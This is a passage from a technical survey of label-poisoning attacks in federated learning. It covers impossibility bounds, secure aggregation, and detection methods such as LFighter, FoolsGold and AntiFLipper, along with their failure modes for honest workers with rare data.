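The lower bound again uses two cases that the server cannot tell apart. Qiao and Valiant construct two distributions, each with its own set of bad batches, so that the full mixture of good and bad batches is identical in both. When $\eta = 0$, larger batches make the difference between the distributions harder to hide. If the distributions differ by a small amount $a$, batches of $J$ samples differ by roughly $a\sqrt J$. The attacker controls only a fraction $\delta$ of the batches and can hide a batch difference of only about $\delta$, so $a$ can be at most on the order of $\delta/\sqrt J$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the limit falls from 0.007 at 100 samples per worker to 0.0007 at 10,000.

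No amount of data removes the term $2\eta$. Unlike $\xi$ in the bound of Peng and colleagues, it is also not multiplied by $\delta$, because the two papers estimate different things. Qiao and Valiant want to recover $p$, and all honest workers might deviate from it in the same direction. Peng and colleagues want the honest workers' own average, so differences between honest workers add error only because the server is uncertain which workers are honest.

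The algorithm that handles $\eta > 0$ takes time exponential in the number of possible values, so it is too slow for a real vocabulary. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) looks for faster methods.

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from distributions to prediction models. Each honest worker draws $J$ labelled examples from the same distribution, and an attacker may replace the entire datasets of fewer than half the workers. The server has access to the datasets and filters them before training.

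1. For every pair of workers, the server finds the model whose average loss differs most between their two datasets. The size of that difference is the discrepancy between them.
2. It trusts a worker whose discrepancy is below a threshold with at least half of the others.
3. It trains on the data of all trusted workers.

A worker that resembles at least half of the others must resemble at least one honest worker, so including it can do little harm. Honest workers pass this test with high probability because their datasets become more alike as $J$ grows. The filter doesn't require the number of bad workers as an input.

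With $R$ honest workers, the resulting model's excess error in many common settings is of order $1/\sqrt{RJ} + \delta/\sqrt J$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten workers with 100 examples each and $\delta = 0.1$, the two terms are 0.033 and 0.010, ignoring constants. With 1,000 workers, the first falls to 0.003 but the second stays at 0.010. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to $\delta/J$ that holds for any number of workers. Adding workers alone therefore can't bring the error to zero, though adding examples per worker can. An honest worker still gains from taking part, since training alone would leave an error of order $1/\sqrt J$, or 0.1 in this example.

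The filter depends on honest datasets being similar. When each honest worker holds a different class, the datasets are all far apart, and the server may reject every worker. More examples make these differences clearer but don't show whether an attack caused them.

### Is the construction too pessimistic?

The bound of Peng and colleagues shows that bad datasets exist, not that they are common, and its proof uses an artificial loss function. But the same argument works for softmax regression with a more natural example. Ten people receive the same promotional emails. Nine mark them as spam and one marks them as legitimate. The tenth person may be an attacker, or may want the emails, in which case one of the other nine may be the attacker. Changing one worker's labels moves its gradient by $\sqrt2\,\|\bar a\|$, where $\bar a$ is the average feature vector of the emails, so the average honest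 gradient differs between the two cases by $\sqrt2\,\|\bar a\|/9$ at every model. To tell the cases apart, the server would need to know whether the tenth person wants the emails, which it can't learn from the messages.

This example relies on honest people disagreeing about the same email, but Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao in which all honest workers use the same correct labelling rule and see different kinds of inputs. It is possible to learn a good model for each honest worker separately, but not one shared model that suits them all. For example, if only one hospital treats a rare disease, no other hospital has scans that could contradict its labels. Farhadkhani and colleagues also use two indistinguishable cases to prove their lower bound under data poisoning.

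In practice, too, an honest worker can be about as unusual as a poisoned one, as the measurements of $\xi$ and $A$ with one class per worker showed. It may still have been possible to find the poisoned worker in those runs, because the bound limits only what a server can guarantee for every dataset with a given $\xi$.

Other experiments by Peng and colleagues show that robust rules can do much better than the worst case. They trained a small perceptron on MNIST with nine honest workers and one that had flipped all its labels. With a fairly uneven split ($\beta = 0.1$), FABA reached 94.3% accuracy, about the same as plain averaging with no flipped labels (94.1%). With the most uneven split ($\beta = 0.01$), the best of five rules reached only 85.1%, compared with 94.6% for plain averaging without flipped labels.

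Some of that nine-point loss would remain even if the server could identify the poisoned worker. At $\beta = 0.01$, one worker may hold almost all the examples of a class, so a server that correctly excluded that worker would lose those examples too.

### When the server sees only the sum

We have assumed so far that the server can see each worker's message. Many federated systems try to prevent this because a message can expose private data. In a typical model that predicts the next word, some parameters belong to a single word and have a non-zero gradient only if the user typed that word. A server that reads the gradient can therefore list the words the user typed.

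Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the messages. Each pair of workers agrees on a random number, the mask, which one worker adds to its message and the other subtracts. All arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, so a masked message looks like a random number. In this example with three workers, the limit is 100.

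| Worker | True value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +40, +25 | 77 |
| 2 | 30 | −40, +61 | 51 |
| 3 | 7 | −25, −61 | 21 |

The numbers sent add up to 149, which wraps around to 49. This is also the sum of the true values, because the workers add each mask once and subtract it once. In training, the workers mask every parameter this way.

Phones often lose their connection, and one missing message would leave masks that no longer cancel. Workers therefore give each other encrypted pieces of the secrets that generate their masks, so that if one worker drops out, the others can help the server reconstruct its masks. But a server could then pretend that a worker had dropped out and unmask its message. To prevent this, each worker adds a second mask to its message, and workers never reveal the pieces for both masks of the same worker. The protocol tolerates the loss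 of up to a third of the workers. With 1,024 workers and about a million 16-bit parameters, it requires 1.73 times as much communication as sending the messages unmasked.

Bonawitz and colleagues analyse curious or dishonest servers, but assume that all workers follow the protocol. Label-poisoned workers do follow it, so their masks cancel correctly and the server receives an accurate sum that includes the effect of the wrong labels.

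If the server sees only the sum of the messages, it cannot use the fact that honest workers send identical messages to spot a poisoned one. Suppose nine honest workers each send 1 and the poisoned worker sends 11. The total is 20, and the correct average is 1. If all ten workers send 2, the total is again 20, but the correct average is 2. A server that saw the individual messages would spot the 11.

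Konstantinov and colleagues prove that a learner that pools all the datasets and ignores which worker supplied each one can't be robust, even if all honest workers share one distribution. For some distributions, its error exceeds $\delta/(8(1-\delta))$ with probability above 1/20, however many examples each worker has. A server that sees only the sum of the workers' full gradients is in the same position as this learner. But the attacker in their proof can replace whole examples, so the exact bound may not hold when only labels are corrupted.

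Plain averaging works under secure aggregation because it needs only the sum of the messages and the number of workers. The trimmed mean has to sort values and FABA has to measure distances between messages, so the server can't run either on masked vectors. In principle, a different secure protocol could compute a robust rule without revealing the messages, but it would need a way to compare hidden numbers, which cancelling masks don't provide.

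Centred clipping is an exception if the only threat is label poisoning. It compares each message with a reference point that the server can send to every worker, so each worker can clip its own difference from that point before masking it. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if the server had done the clipping. A poisoned worker will clip correctly because it follows the protocol, but a Byzantine worker could skip this step.

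A server could also split the workers into groups, apply secure aggregation within each group, and use a robust rule on the group totals. This gives up some privacy, because each total covers fewer workers. It also lets one poisoned worker corrupt its whole group's total. If ten of 100 workers are poisoned and each of ten groups contains one, every total is corrupted and the robust rule has no clean majority to rely on.

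## Finding poisoned workers with extra information

The impossibility proof of Peng and colleagues applies to a server that sees only the workers' messages and must handle any dataset. Detection methods get around it by adding an assumption about how poisoned workers differ from honest ones, some examples whose labels the server trusts, or an extra report from each worker, and a method is only as reliable as what it adds.

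### LFighter: the two classes in dispute

*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) assumes that all poisoned workers relabel the same source class as the same target class. Its method is named after the journal version, *LFighter* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024).

The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, and its gradients have the same form as in softmax regression, with the previous layer's output $h$ in place of the features. Suppose the attackers relabel dogs as cats, and the model assigns a picture of a dog a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat". An honest worker's gradient is $-0.4h$ at the dog neuron and $+0.4h$ at the cat neuron. A poisoned worker's gradient points in the opposite direction, with $+0.6h$ at the dog neuron and $-0.6h$ at the cat neuron.

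All workers label the other eight classes the same way, so the gradients at the neurons for those classes shrink as the model learns. The gradients at the dog and cat neurons stay large throughout training because the two groups of workers label dogs differently, and no model can fit both groups' labels.

Jebreel and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters. One worker trained on its CIFAR-10 images twice, once with correct labels and once with its cats relabelled as dogs. The angle between the two messages was 0.4° over the whole model, 69° over the output layer, and 115° over the cat and dog neurons alone. A rule that measures distances between whole messages would therefore have little evidence of the poisoning.

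The first of these figures may exaggerate the problem. The reported length of the whole message implies that one round of training moved the model by about 3,500 units, compared with less than 1 for the output layer. Weights rarely move that far, but ResNets also store bookkeeping values, such as the number of batches processed. These values don't depend on the labels, and they may have dominated the comparison.

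When the data are i.i.d. or moderately uneven, each round of LFighter runs as follows.

1. The server works out each worker's gradient from the model it returned, and keeps only the output layer.
2. For each neuron, it adds up the lengths of all workers' gradients. It takes the two neurons with the largest totals as the source and target classes.
3. Using only the gradients at those two neurons, it splits the workers into two clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups points around two centres.
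4. For each worker, it finds the largest angle to any other worker in the same cluster. The average of these angles measures how loose the cluster is. The server multiplies it by the cluster's share of the workers.
5. It discards the cluster with the lower score and averages the models of the other.

The server discards the cluster with the lower score, which tends to be small, tight or both. With six poisoned workers at an average angle of 30° and 14 honest ones at 60°, the scores are $0.3 \times 30 = 9$ and $0.7 \times 60 = 42$, so the server discards the poisoned cluster. If the clusters are equal in size, it discards the tighter one, which is how the method can work with half the workers poisoned. But the rule can pick the wrong cluster. If twelve honest workers have very similar data and an average angle of 20°, they score 12, while eight poisoned workers with varied data and an average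 angle of 40° score 16, so the server discards the honest majority.

The rule also discards a cluster in every round, even if no worker is poisoned. This did little harm in the experiments without an attack, where source-class accuracy was about as stable as under plain averaging. It could do more harm if the smaller cluster held data that no other workers had.

LFighter needs a different procedure when each worker holds a single class, because honest workers then form one cluster per class. The server uses HDBSCAN, which infers the number of clusters from how densely the points lie. If attackers relabel sevens as ones, their gradients form a cluster close to that of the honest workers with ones, since both groups push the model towards predicting "1". For each cluster, the server finds the neuron with the longest average gradient. If two clusters share that neuron, it discards the smaller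 cluster. It also discards every worker that fits no cluster, to exclude lone attackers.

This works only if honest workers with the target class outnumber the attackers and at least two workers hold each honest class. In the experiment, each of the 100 workers held one digit, with ten holding sevens and ten holding ones. If only ten workers take part and each holds a different digit, no honest worker shares a class with another, so the rule for outliers applies to all of them. The server must also know which procedure to use. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that it plot the gradients, ask workers which classes they hold, or infer the classes from the signs of the output layer's gradients.

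The tests of LFighter covered MNIST with 100 workers, and CIFAR-10 and film reviews with 20 each. LFighter kept source-class accuracy high with up to half the workers poisoned, including on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet split ($\beta = 1$), where every other method tested got worse. In that setting with 40% of workers poisoned, the standard deviation of LFighter's source-class accuracy over training was 15% of its mean, compared with 28% under plain averaging and 14% with no attack. In the one-class setting, however, the attackers came from the ten workers with sevens, so four attackers made up 40% of that group but only 4% of all workers.

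### FoolsGold: one attacker behind many workers

An attacker who registers many accounts usually uses them all for the same goal. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) call these accounts sybils and detect them by comparing workers' messages over the whole of training. Workers whose messages are unusually similar probably belong to one attacker.

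The first experiment tested the effect of sybils on plain averaging. Ten honest workers, each holding images of a different MNIST digit, trained a softmax classifier. Adding one worker whose ones were labelled as sevens made the model classify 35.9% of ones as sevens. Adding a second such worker raised this to 96.2%, because two workers then labelled ones as sevens and only one labelled them correctly.

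Their defence, FoolsGold, adds up each worker's messages over all rounds so far and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If worker $i$ resembles worker $j$, but $j$ resembles a third worker even more closely, the server "pardons" $i$ by reducing the similarity counted against it. Each worker's weight is then 1 minus its highest similarity to any other worker. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and stretches them so that anything below about 0.38 becomes 0 and anything above about 0.62 becomes 1. Two poisoned workers with a similarity of 0.95 start with a weight of 0.05 each and end with 0.

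FoolsGold doesn't need the number of attackers as an input, and the resemblance between sybils is easier to detect when there are more of them. It largely stopped an attack by 990 sybils on ten honest workers. It did worst against a single poisoned worker, which resembles no other worker and so keeps its full weight. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a defence against small numbers of attackers. They also note that sybils could hide by adding random noise to one message and subtracting it from another. A label-poisoned worker can't do this, because it follows the protocol when computing its messages.

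Honest workers with similar data are the main difficulty. Two honest workers with a similarity of 0.7 get a weight of 0.3, which the last step turns into 0 if some other worker resembles nobody. Fung and colleagues varied how much data the workers had in common, and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time in every combination. But when Jebreel and colleagues tested i.i.d. MNIST, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Their workers made three passes over their data before reporting, whereas Fung and colleagues' workers sent a gradient from a small batch. Longer local training averages out much of the random variation that made honest workers look different, which may explain the disagreement.

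Comparing every pair of workers is also resource-intensive, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes. A thousand workers form 499,500 pairs, and the server has to store a running total for each worker.

### A clean validation set on the server

A server with its own correctly labelled examples can test what each worker has learned. *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* describes a way to do this class by class. The server measures the global model's accuracy on each class and defines the class's risk as 1 minus that accuracy. It then measures the accuracy of each worker's model on each class, multiplies each accuracy by that class's risk and adds up the results for each worker. It includes only the workers with the highest totals in the average.

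Suppose the global model scores 0.24, 0.55 and 0.57 on three classes, so the risks are 0.76, 0.45 and 0.43.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Average accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 1.19 |
| Worker B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.09 |

Workers A and B have the same average accuracy, but B is weak on the class where the global model is getting worse, so the server prefers A.

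The main experiment had 20 workers with strongly skewed shares of MNIST, and five of them relabelled 5s as 8s. The method reached 88.3% accuracy overall and 66% on 5s. The trimmed mean reached 67.2% overall and FLTrust reached 72.5%, but both scored 0% on 5s. FLTrust, an earlier method that also uses clean data, trains a model on the server's own examples and gives more weight to workers whose updates point in a direction closer to the server's. Poisoned workers have correct labels for nine of the ten classes, so their updates can still point roughly the right way. After 100 rounds, they had 10% of the total weight.

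The method has two demanding requirements: the server must know what share of the workers is poisoned, and it must have a clean labelled set. The clean set was 5% of the size of the training data, or about 3,000 images for MNIST, spread evenly over the classes. A server with that many labelled digits could train a usable classifier without any workers. For medical scans or private messages, such a set may be impossible to get. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) call the assumption of a clean validation set unrealistic when discussing graph data. Errors in the set matter most in the attacked class, because they could let a poisoned worker outscore an honest one.

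*BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), a small study of network security, suggests that a heavily poisoned worker can stand out. Three workers learned to separate attacks on a network from harmless traffic, and one of them flipped a share of its labels. Each worker trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and the server pooled all the trees.

| Labels flipped | Poisoned worker's own accuracy | Pooled model |
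|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The pooled model hardly changed because 200 honest trees outvoted 100 poisoned ones. This is little evidence about averaging gradients, which involves no such vote. The poisoned worker's own forest did get worse, and Muallem and colleagues conclude that a server with a shared validation set could flag that worker once 40% of its labels were wrong.

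The evidence is thin because it comes from a single run. The last row is also puzzling. If a worker flips a random 60% of its labels in a two-class problem, most labels for both kinds of traffic become wrong, so a forest trained on these labels should score well below 50%. The labels may not have been flipped as described. Overall accuracy would also be a poor way to detect an attacker who relabels only one class out of many.

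### Accuracy reports from the workers

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) checks the global model against each worker's labels, rather than each worker's model against clean labels, so the server needs no data of its own. If honest workers have mostly shaped the global model, its predictions should differ from wrong labels.

In each round, a routine on the worker's device runs the global model on the local training examples and reports its accuracy. The server gives each of the $N$ workers a trust score, initially $1/N$, and changes it by

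$$\pm\,0.1\,(\text{reported accuracy} - \text{average accuracy})^2,$$

upwards for workers above the average and downwards for those below. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. From the third round on, it counts how often each worker's trust is below 0.0005, and after six such rounds it excludes the worker for good. The remaining workers' trust scores serve as their weights in the average.

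Suppose 40 of 100 workers have flipped all their labels, and the model's accuracy is 95% on honest labels and 5% on flipped ones. The average accuracy across workers is 59%. A poisoned worker is 54 points below this average and loses $0.1 \times 0.54^2 = 0.029$ of trust. This is more than its initial trust of 0.01, so its weight immediately falls to zero.

The experiments used a similar attack, in which 40% of the workers swapped the labels of five pairs of classes, such as 0 with 1. The table gives test accuracy averaged over all rounds, with $\beta = 1$ for the Dirichlet splits.

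| Method | MNIST, i.i.d. | MNIST, Dirichlet | CIFAR-10, i.i.d. | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 51.9% | 54.0% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 96.2% | 95.6% | 63.8% | 59.7% |
| FoolsGold | 0.4% | 3.6% | 70.1% | 56.0% |
| LFighter | 97.5% | 96.8% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| AntiFLipper | 97.1% | 96.8% | 70.1% | 68.2% |

AntiFLipper found every poisoned worker and excluded no honest one in these runs. Its server took about 3 milliseconds per round to combine the MNIST models, compared with 120 milliseconds for LFighter, but checking the model adds about 11% to each worker's computation. LFighter also did well, although its design assumes an attack on one pair of classes and this attack involved all ten.

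FoolsGold's 0.4% accuracy is far below the 10% that random guessing would give. A model can only be wrong this consistently if it has learned the swapped labels, so FoolsGold must have given most of the weight to the poisoned workers. Jebreel and colleagues' explanation, that honest workers looked too much alike, fits better than Rahman and colleagues' explanation, that honest workers differed too much. FoolsGold did even worse on i.i.d. data, where honest workers differ less.

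AntiFLipper depends on workers reporting their accuracy truthfully. A worker that can report the average accuracy instead of its own avoids any penalty, so Rahman and colleagues assume that secure hardware or a verified app protects the routine. This assumption would be strong for Byzantine workers, but it is natural here because a label-poisoned worker follows the protocol by definition. Subtler attacks are harder to detect. A worker with balanced data that relabels only its dog images reports an accuracy about ten points too low, but an honest worker with difficult images may be just as far below average.

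*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P, 2026) uses the training loss that each worker reports. The server computes the relative change in each worker's loss since the previous round and flags the worker if its loss jumps, or if it barely changes while still high. A flagged worker has less weight for the next few rounds and regains its full weight if it isn't flagged again. With MNIST divided unevenly among five workers, one of them malicious, accuracy after 20 rounds was 84%, compared with 41% for plain averaging.

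This experiment did not test label flipping, because the malicious worker reported false losses, which a label-poisoned worker does not do. Something besides the false reports must also have lowered the accuracy to 41%, such as harmful updates from the same worker, since plain averaging does not use the reported losses. A worker whose labels are wrong from the start should not show a sudden jump in loss. Its loss might stay high and flat, because the global model's predictions keep disagreeing with its labels, and the second condition could then catch it. But an honest worker with badly lit photographs might show the same curve.

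### Why proofs of correct computation do not help

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. In distributed learning, a worker could commit to its dataset before training and then prove in every round that it computed its message from that dataset. Boudou and colleagues recommend such proofs against Byzantine workers, but point out that they do not protect against data poisoning. If a worker has labelled its sevens as twos, the gradient it sends is the correct gradient for those labels, and the proof is valid because it covers only the calculation.

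Such proofs can still limit attackers. A worker that multiplies its message by ten would fail the check, and so would one that relabels its images every round, because it must keep to its original dataset. Rahman and colleagues also mention verifiable computation as a way to protect AntiFLipper's accuracy reports. A proof would help expose a poisoned worker there, because the worker would have to report truthfully how badly the global model fits its labels.

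### Honest workers with rare data

Each method looks for a sign of poisoning that some honest workers also show.

| Method | Sign of poisoning | Honest worker that may show it |
|---|---|---|
| LFighter | Belongs to a small, tight cluster, or to none | The only worker with a particular class |
| FoolsGold | Resembles another worker | One of two clinics with similar patients |
| Validation set | Weak on classes the global model gets wrong | A worker with no examples of those classes |
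| AntiFLipper | Labels disagree with the global model | A worker whose examples the model has not learned |
| Loss trend | Loss jumps, or stays high and flat | A worker with few or difficult examples |

All of these methods except FoolsGold become less reliable as honest workers' data diverge. FoolsGold is less likely to penalize a worker whose data are rare. *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* shows the problem in a plot of workers' gradients on Fashion-MNIST. The honest workers formed a tight group well away from the poisoned ones when the data were i.i.d., but with skewed data they were so far from one another that the poisoned ones no longer stood out.

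AntiFLipper's formula can easily penalize an honest worker for having rare data. With 100 workers, an honest one whose reported accuracy is 32 points below average loses all its trust in the first round. Even a steady gap of five points removes nearly all of it in about 38 rounds, ignoring the rescaling. The mistake can also reinforce itself, because as the worker's weight falls, the model learns less from its examples, so its reported accuracy stays low and the server keeps lowering its trust. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that severe skew, accidental label errors and poisoning may look identical to the server. They tested no skew more severe than $\beta = 1$, so their report of perfect detection doesn't cover workers with only one or two classes.

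False exclusion harms people whose data are unusual, such as patients of the only hospital that treats a rare disease, or speakers of a dialect that few other users write in. They contribute data and get back a model that has not learned from it. False exclusion also harms people elsewhere who need a model that has learned from those data, such as a patient with the same disease at another hospital. In the experiment where attackers relabelled fives as eights, the trimmed mean, the median and Krum all left the model unable to recognise a single nine, even though the attackers had not relabelled any nines.

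## Whether label poisoning is weaker than a Byzantine attack

A server that can't find the poisoned workers can still use a rule designed for Byzantine ones, because every label-poisoned worker fits the Byzantine model. Such a rule also guards against messages that no wrong label could produce. How useful that extra protection is depends on how much weaker label poisoning is than a Byzantine attack, and three theoretical results seem to disagree on that. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that data poisoning can reproduce gradient attacks in personalised federated learning. In 2024, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the best achievable training error is the same under both threats, up to constant factors. In 2026, Boudou and colleagues proved that Byzantine workers can harm performance on unseen data more than data poisoning can.

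In all three papers, the poisoner can choose whole examples, including their features, so the results apply to label poisoning only where the proofs don't rely on altered features.

### From a gradient attack to a set of labels

In the personalised setting of the 2022 paper, the $N$ users' local models $\theta_n$ and the global model $\rho$ together minimise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(L_n(\theta_n) + \lambda\,\|\rho-\theta_n\|^2\Big),$$

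where $L_n$ adds up the losses on user $n$'s examples. Each user sends the gradient of its own penalty term, $2\lambda(\rho-\theta_n)$, and the server moves $\rho$ against the sum of these messages. A gradient attacker sends some other vector.

Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that the local losses are convex, that the server's step size is constant, and that the attacker's messages converge to a limit $g^\infty$. They also assume that any user with enough data can bring its local model as close as it likes to a model of its choice, which they prove for linear and logistic regression. Under these assumptions, if a gradient attack can bring the global model to some target, the attacker can also use a dataset to bring it as close to that target as desired.

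In a small example of the construction, nine honest users each fit a single number, and they have so much data that their local models stay at 2. The attacker wants the global model to settle at 5.

1. With $\rho = 5$, each honest user sends $2\lambda(5-2) = 6\lambda$, which makes $54\lambda$ in total. The global model stays at 5 only if the attacker sends $-54\lambda$.
2. A user whose local model is 32 sends $2\lambda(5-32) = -54\lambda$, which is exactly the message required.
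3. The attacker therefore draws ordinary features $a$ at random and labels each of them $32a$. With enough such examples, its local model settles near 32.

The attacker labels its features with an "attack model" of 32 because labelling them with the target model of 5 would make the global model settle at only 2.3. In general, the attack model is the target minus $g^\infty/(2\lambda)$. In this example, that equals ten times the target, minus the sum of the other users' models, which is the same formula a Byzantine worker uses to control a plain average. The attack model therefore has to be farther from the target as more users take part.

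The general construction is a label-only attack, since the attacker chooses only the labels. The theorem guarantees that some number of examples is enough for the attack, but does not give that number.

In linear regression, the number of examples needed can be small because labels can be any size. With $\lambda = 1$ and every feature equal to 1, ten examples labelled 32 bring the global model to 4.54, and a hundred bring it to 4.95. A single example labelled 86 brings it to exactly 5. Adding examples has a greater effect here because the local loss is a sum, whereas the protocol of Peng and colleagues uses an average.

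Classification is much harder for the attacker. In logistic regression with labels of 1 and $-1$ and every feature equal to 1, a weight of 32 gives the label $-1$ a probability of about $e^{-32}$. The attacker would expect to see that label once in about 80 trillion examples, and without it, a weight of 32 is hard to tell from a weight of 40. The 2,000 artificial images in the MNIST attack of Farhadkhani and colleagues avoid this problem because they are near the boundary between classes, where examples carry far more information. Against 60,000 honest images, they were enough to make the global model classify 0s as 1s, 1s as 2s, and so on. Some of the images had pixel values outside the valid range, and a version with only valid values needed significantly more data. For classifiers, then, the theorem shows that a label-only attack exists but doesn't show that it is feasible.

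The attacker also has to know what the honest users would send at the target. A gradient attacker can work this out during training by computing the sum of all messages from the change in the global model and subtracting its own. A label poisoner that fixes its data in advance has to know or guess the honest users' data.

Boudou and colleagues object that the equivalence covers only plain averaging, which offers no protection against bad workers. They are right about the squared penalty, but the theorem also covers a penalty on the plain distance, $\lambda\|\rho-\theta_n\|$. The best global model is then the geometric median of the local models, which is a robust rule. The server ignores messages longer than $\lambda$, the maximum this penalty allows, so poisoners and gradient attackers face the same limit. In the MNIST experiment, one gradient attacker among ten honest users took over the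 global model under the squared penalty but failed under the plain one. Equivalence can therefore also mean that both attacks are weak.

The theorem doesn't apply to most deep networks. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function the network computes, so a user's data can't determine a unique set of parameters. The theory still applies when only the last layer is trained.

### Matching limits on training error

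The 2024 paper returns to a single shared model, with $f$ bad workers out of $n$. Farhadkhani and colleagues measure the error as the amount by which the honest workers' average loss exceeds its minimum. They assume that gradients change smoothly, and that the squared length of the average honest gradient is at least $2\mu$ times this excess loss, so the loss can't flatten out far from its minimum. They also assume that the honest workers' squared distances from their average gradient have a mean of at most $\zeta^2$. No algorithm of the kind they consider can then guarantee an error below

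$$\frac{f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{4\mu}$$

under data poisoning, however long it runs.

The proof again uses two situations that the server can't tell apart. Suppose $n = 10$, $f = 1$ and $\zeta = \mu = 1$, and the loss is $\tfrac14(\theta - x)^2$. Nine workers hold the value $x = 0$ and the tenth holds $x = 6$. If the tenth worker is poisoned, the best model is 0. If it is honest and one of the others is poisoned, the best model is $6/9 = 0.67$. The safest choice is halfway, at 0.33, where the loss is 0.028 above its minimum in both situations, which is exactly the bound. This loss is least squares with a feature of 1 and a label of $x$, so wrong labels alone are enough for the proof.

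Farhadkhani and colleagues derive the upper bound on the error by assuming that the bad workers are Byzantine. When the honest workers send momentum and the server takes a trimmed mean, the error falls to the order of $(f/n)\,\zeta^2/\mu$. An algorithm designed only for data poisoning could therefore reduce this error by at most a constant factor, so they conclude that Byzantine defences are not overkill for data poisoning.

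That constant can be large. With one bad worker in ten, the guarantee for Byzantine workers is $3.8\,\zeta^2/\mu$, about 137 times the lower bound. The proof also requires $f$ to stay a fixed proportion below $n/2$, because the guarantee weakens quickly as $f$ approaches that limit. With 15 workers, the guarantee is $54\,\zeta^2/\mu$ for $f=5$ and $1{,}512\,\zeta^2/\mu$ for $f=7$. Byzantine workers could therefore be much more harmful than poisoned ones without contradicting the theorem, especially when they make up nearly half of all workers.

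Bad workers also slow training down. The number of rounds needed to average out sampling noise is proportional to $(1+f)/n$, so one bad worker in ten roughly doubles it. The slowdown occurs even if all honest workers have the same data distribution, in which case $\zeta = 0$ and the bad workers cause no lasting error.

The comparison covers only attacks that try to raise the average loss. A targeted attack, such as relabeling dogs as cats, may barely change that average, and Farhadkhani and colleagues leave open how label poisoning compares with Byzantine attacks in that case.

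### Wrong labels inside honest workers' data

If the data is partly corruptible, meaning an attacker may also alter $c$ of the $J$ examples on each remaining worker, the best achievable error increases by a term of order $(c/J)\,\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ again bounds the variance of gradients within one worker's correct data.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that this term is unavoidable by giving every worker the same dataset, so that more workers add no information. With $\sigma = \mu = 1$, let 90 of the 100 training examples have the label 0 and ten have the label 6. The best model is 0 if the ten 6s are wrong, and 0.67 if they are right and ten of the 0s are wrong. This is the same argument as in the earlier example, with training examples in place of workers.

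A clinic whose scans all look alike has a small $\sigma^2$, so its mislabelled scans stand out even if the clinic differs greatly from the others (a large $\zeta^2$). The clinic has to do the trimming itself, because the server never receives the gradients of individual scans. This requires a separate gradient for every scan in every round, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

### Why one bound has δ and another δ²

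Peng and colleagues' lower bound for a server that doesn't know the membership is proportional to $\delta^2$, while the 2024 bound is proportional to $f/n = \delta$. At $\delta = 0.01$, $\delta^2$ and $\delta$ differ by a factor of 100, but the two bounds use different measures of heterogeneity.

| Result | Measure of heterogeneity | Measure of error | Lower bound, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
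| Peng and colleagues | Largest distance from the average honest gradient, $\xi$ | Squared gradient | $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$ |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024 | Mean squared distance from that average, $\zeta^2$ | Excess loss | $\delta\,\zeta^2/\mu$ |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | Largest distance between two honest users' models, $D$ | Distance from the average honest model | $\delta D$ |

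Suppose that the tenth worker in the ten-worker example is honest. Its gradient is 2.67 from the honest average, and the gradients of the other eight honest workers are each 0.33 from that average. The largest squared distance is $\xi^2 = 7.1$, but the mean over all nine is only 0.89, because the other eight squared distances are about 0.11. When a minority of size $\delta$ is at distance $\xi$ and the rest are close together, $\zeta^2$ is about $\delta\xi^2$, so $\delta\zeta^2$ is about $\delta^2\xi^2$. In this example, $\delta\zeta^2$ is 0.089 and $\delta^2\xi^2$ is 0.071. For this loss the squared gradient equals $\mu$ times the excess loss, so the bounds agree.

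The odd worker has to be more extreme when there are fewer bad workers, which a fixed $\zeta^2$ does not show. With one bad worker in 100, the odd worker's label in the proof is 19.9 instead of 6, and $\xi^2$ rises to 97.

The 2022 result concerns a distance, so squaring it also gives $\delta^2$. If nine honest users all want the model 0, the server has to return 0 even if a tenth user is poisoned and has data that favor 1. If the tenth user is instead honest and one of the other nine is poisoned, the server receives the same data and again returns 0, although the average of the models the honest users want is now $1/9$.

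When each worker holds its own class, all workers are at a similar distance from the average, and $\zeta^2$ is close to $\xi^2$. The 2024 guarantee is then of order $\delta\xi^2$, which is ten times $\delta^2\xi^2$ if one worker in ten is poisoned. The 2024 lower bound comes from lopsided data like the example's, so it doesn't rule out a better method for this case.

### How one training example can change the model

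Boudou and colleagues use uniform stability to study how well training loss predicts the loss on new data. An algorithm is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if replacing a single example in the honest data never changes the resulting model's expected loss on any test example by more than $\varepsilon$. The expected gap between its training loss and its loss on new data is then at most $\varepsilon$, because a model that hardly depends on any one example can't have memorised its training data.

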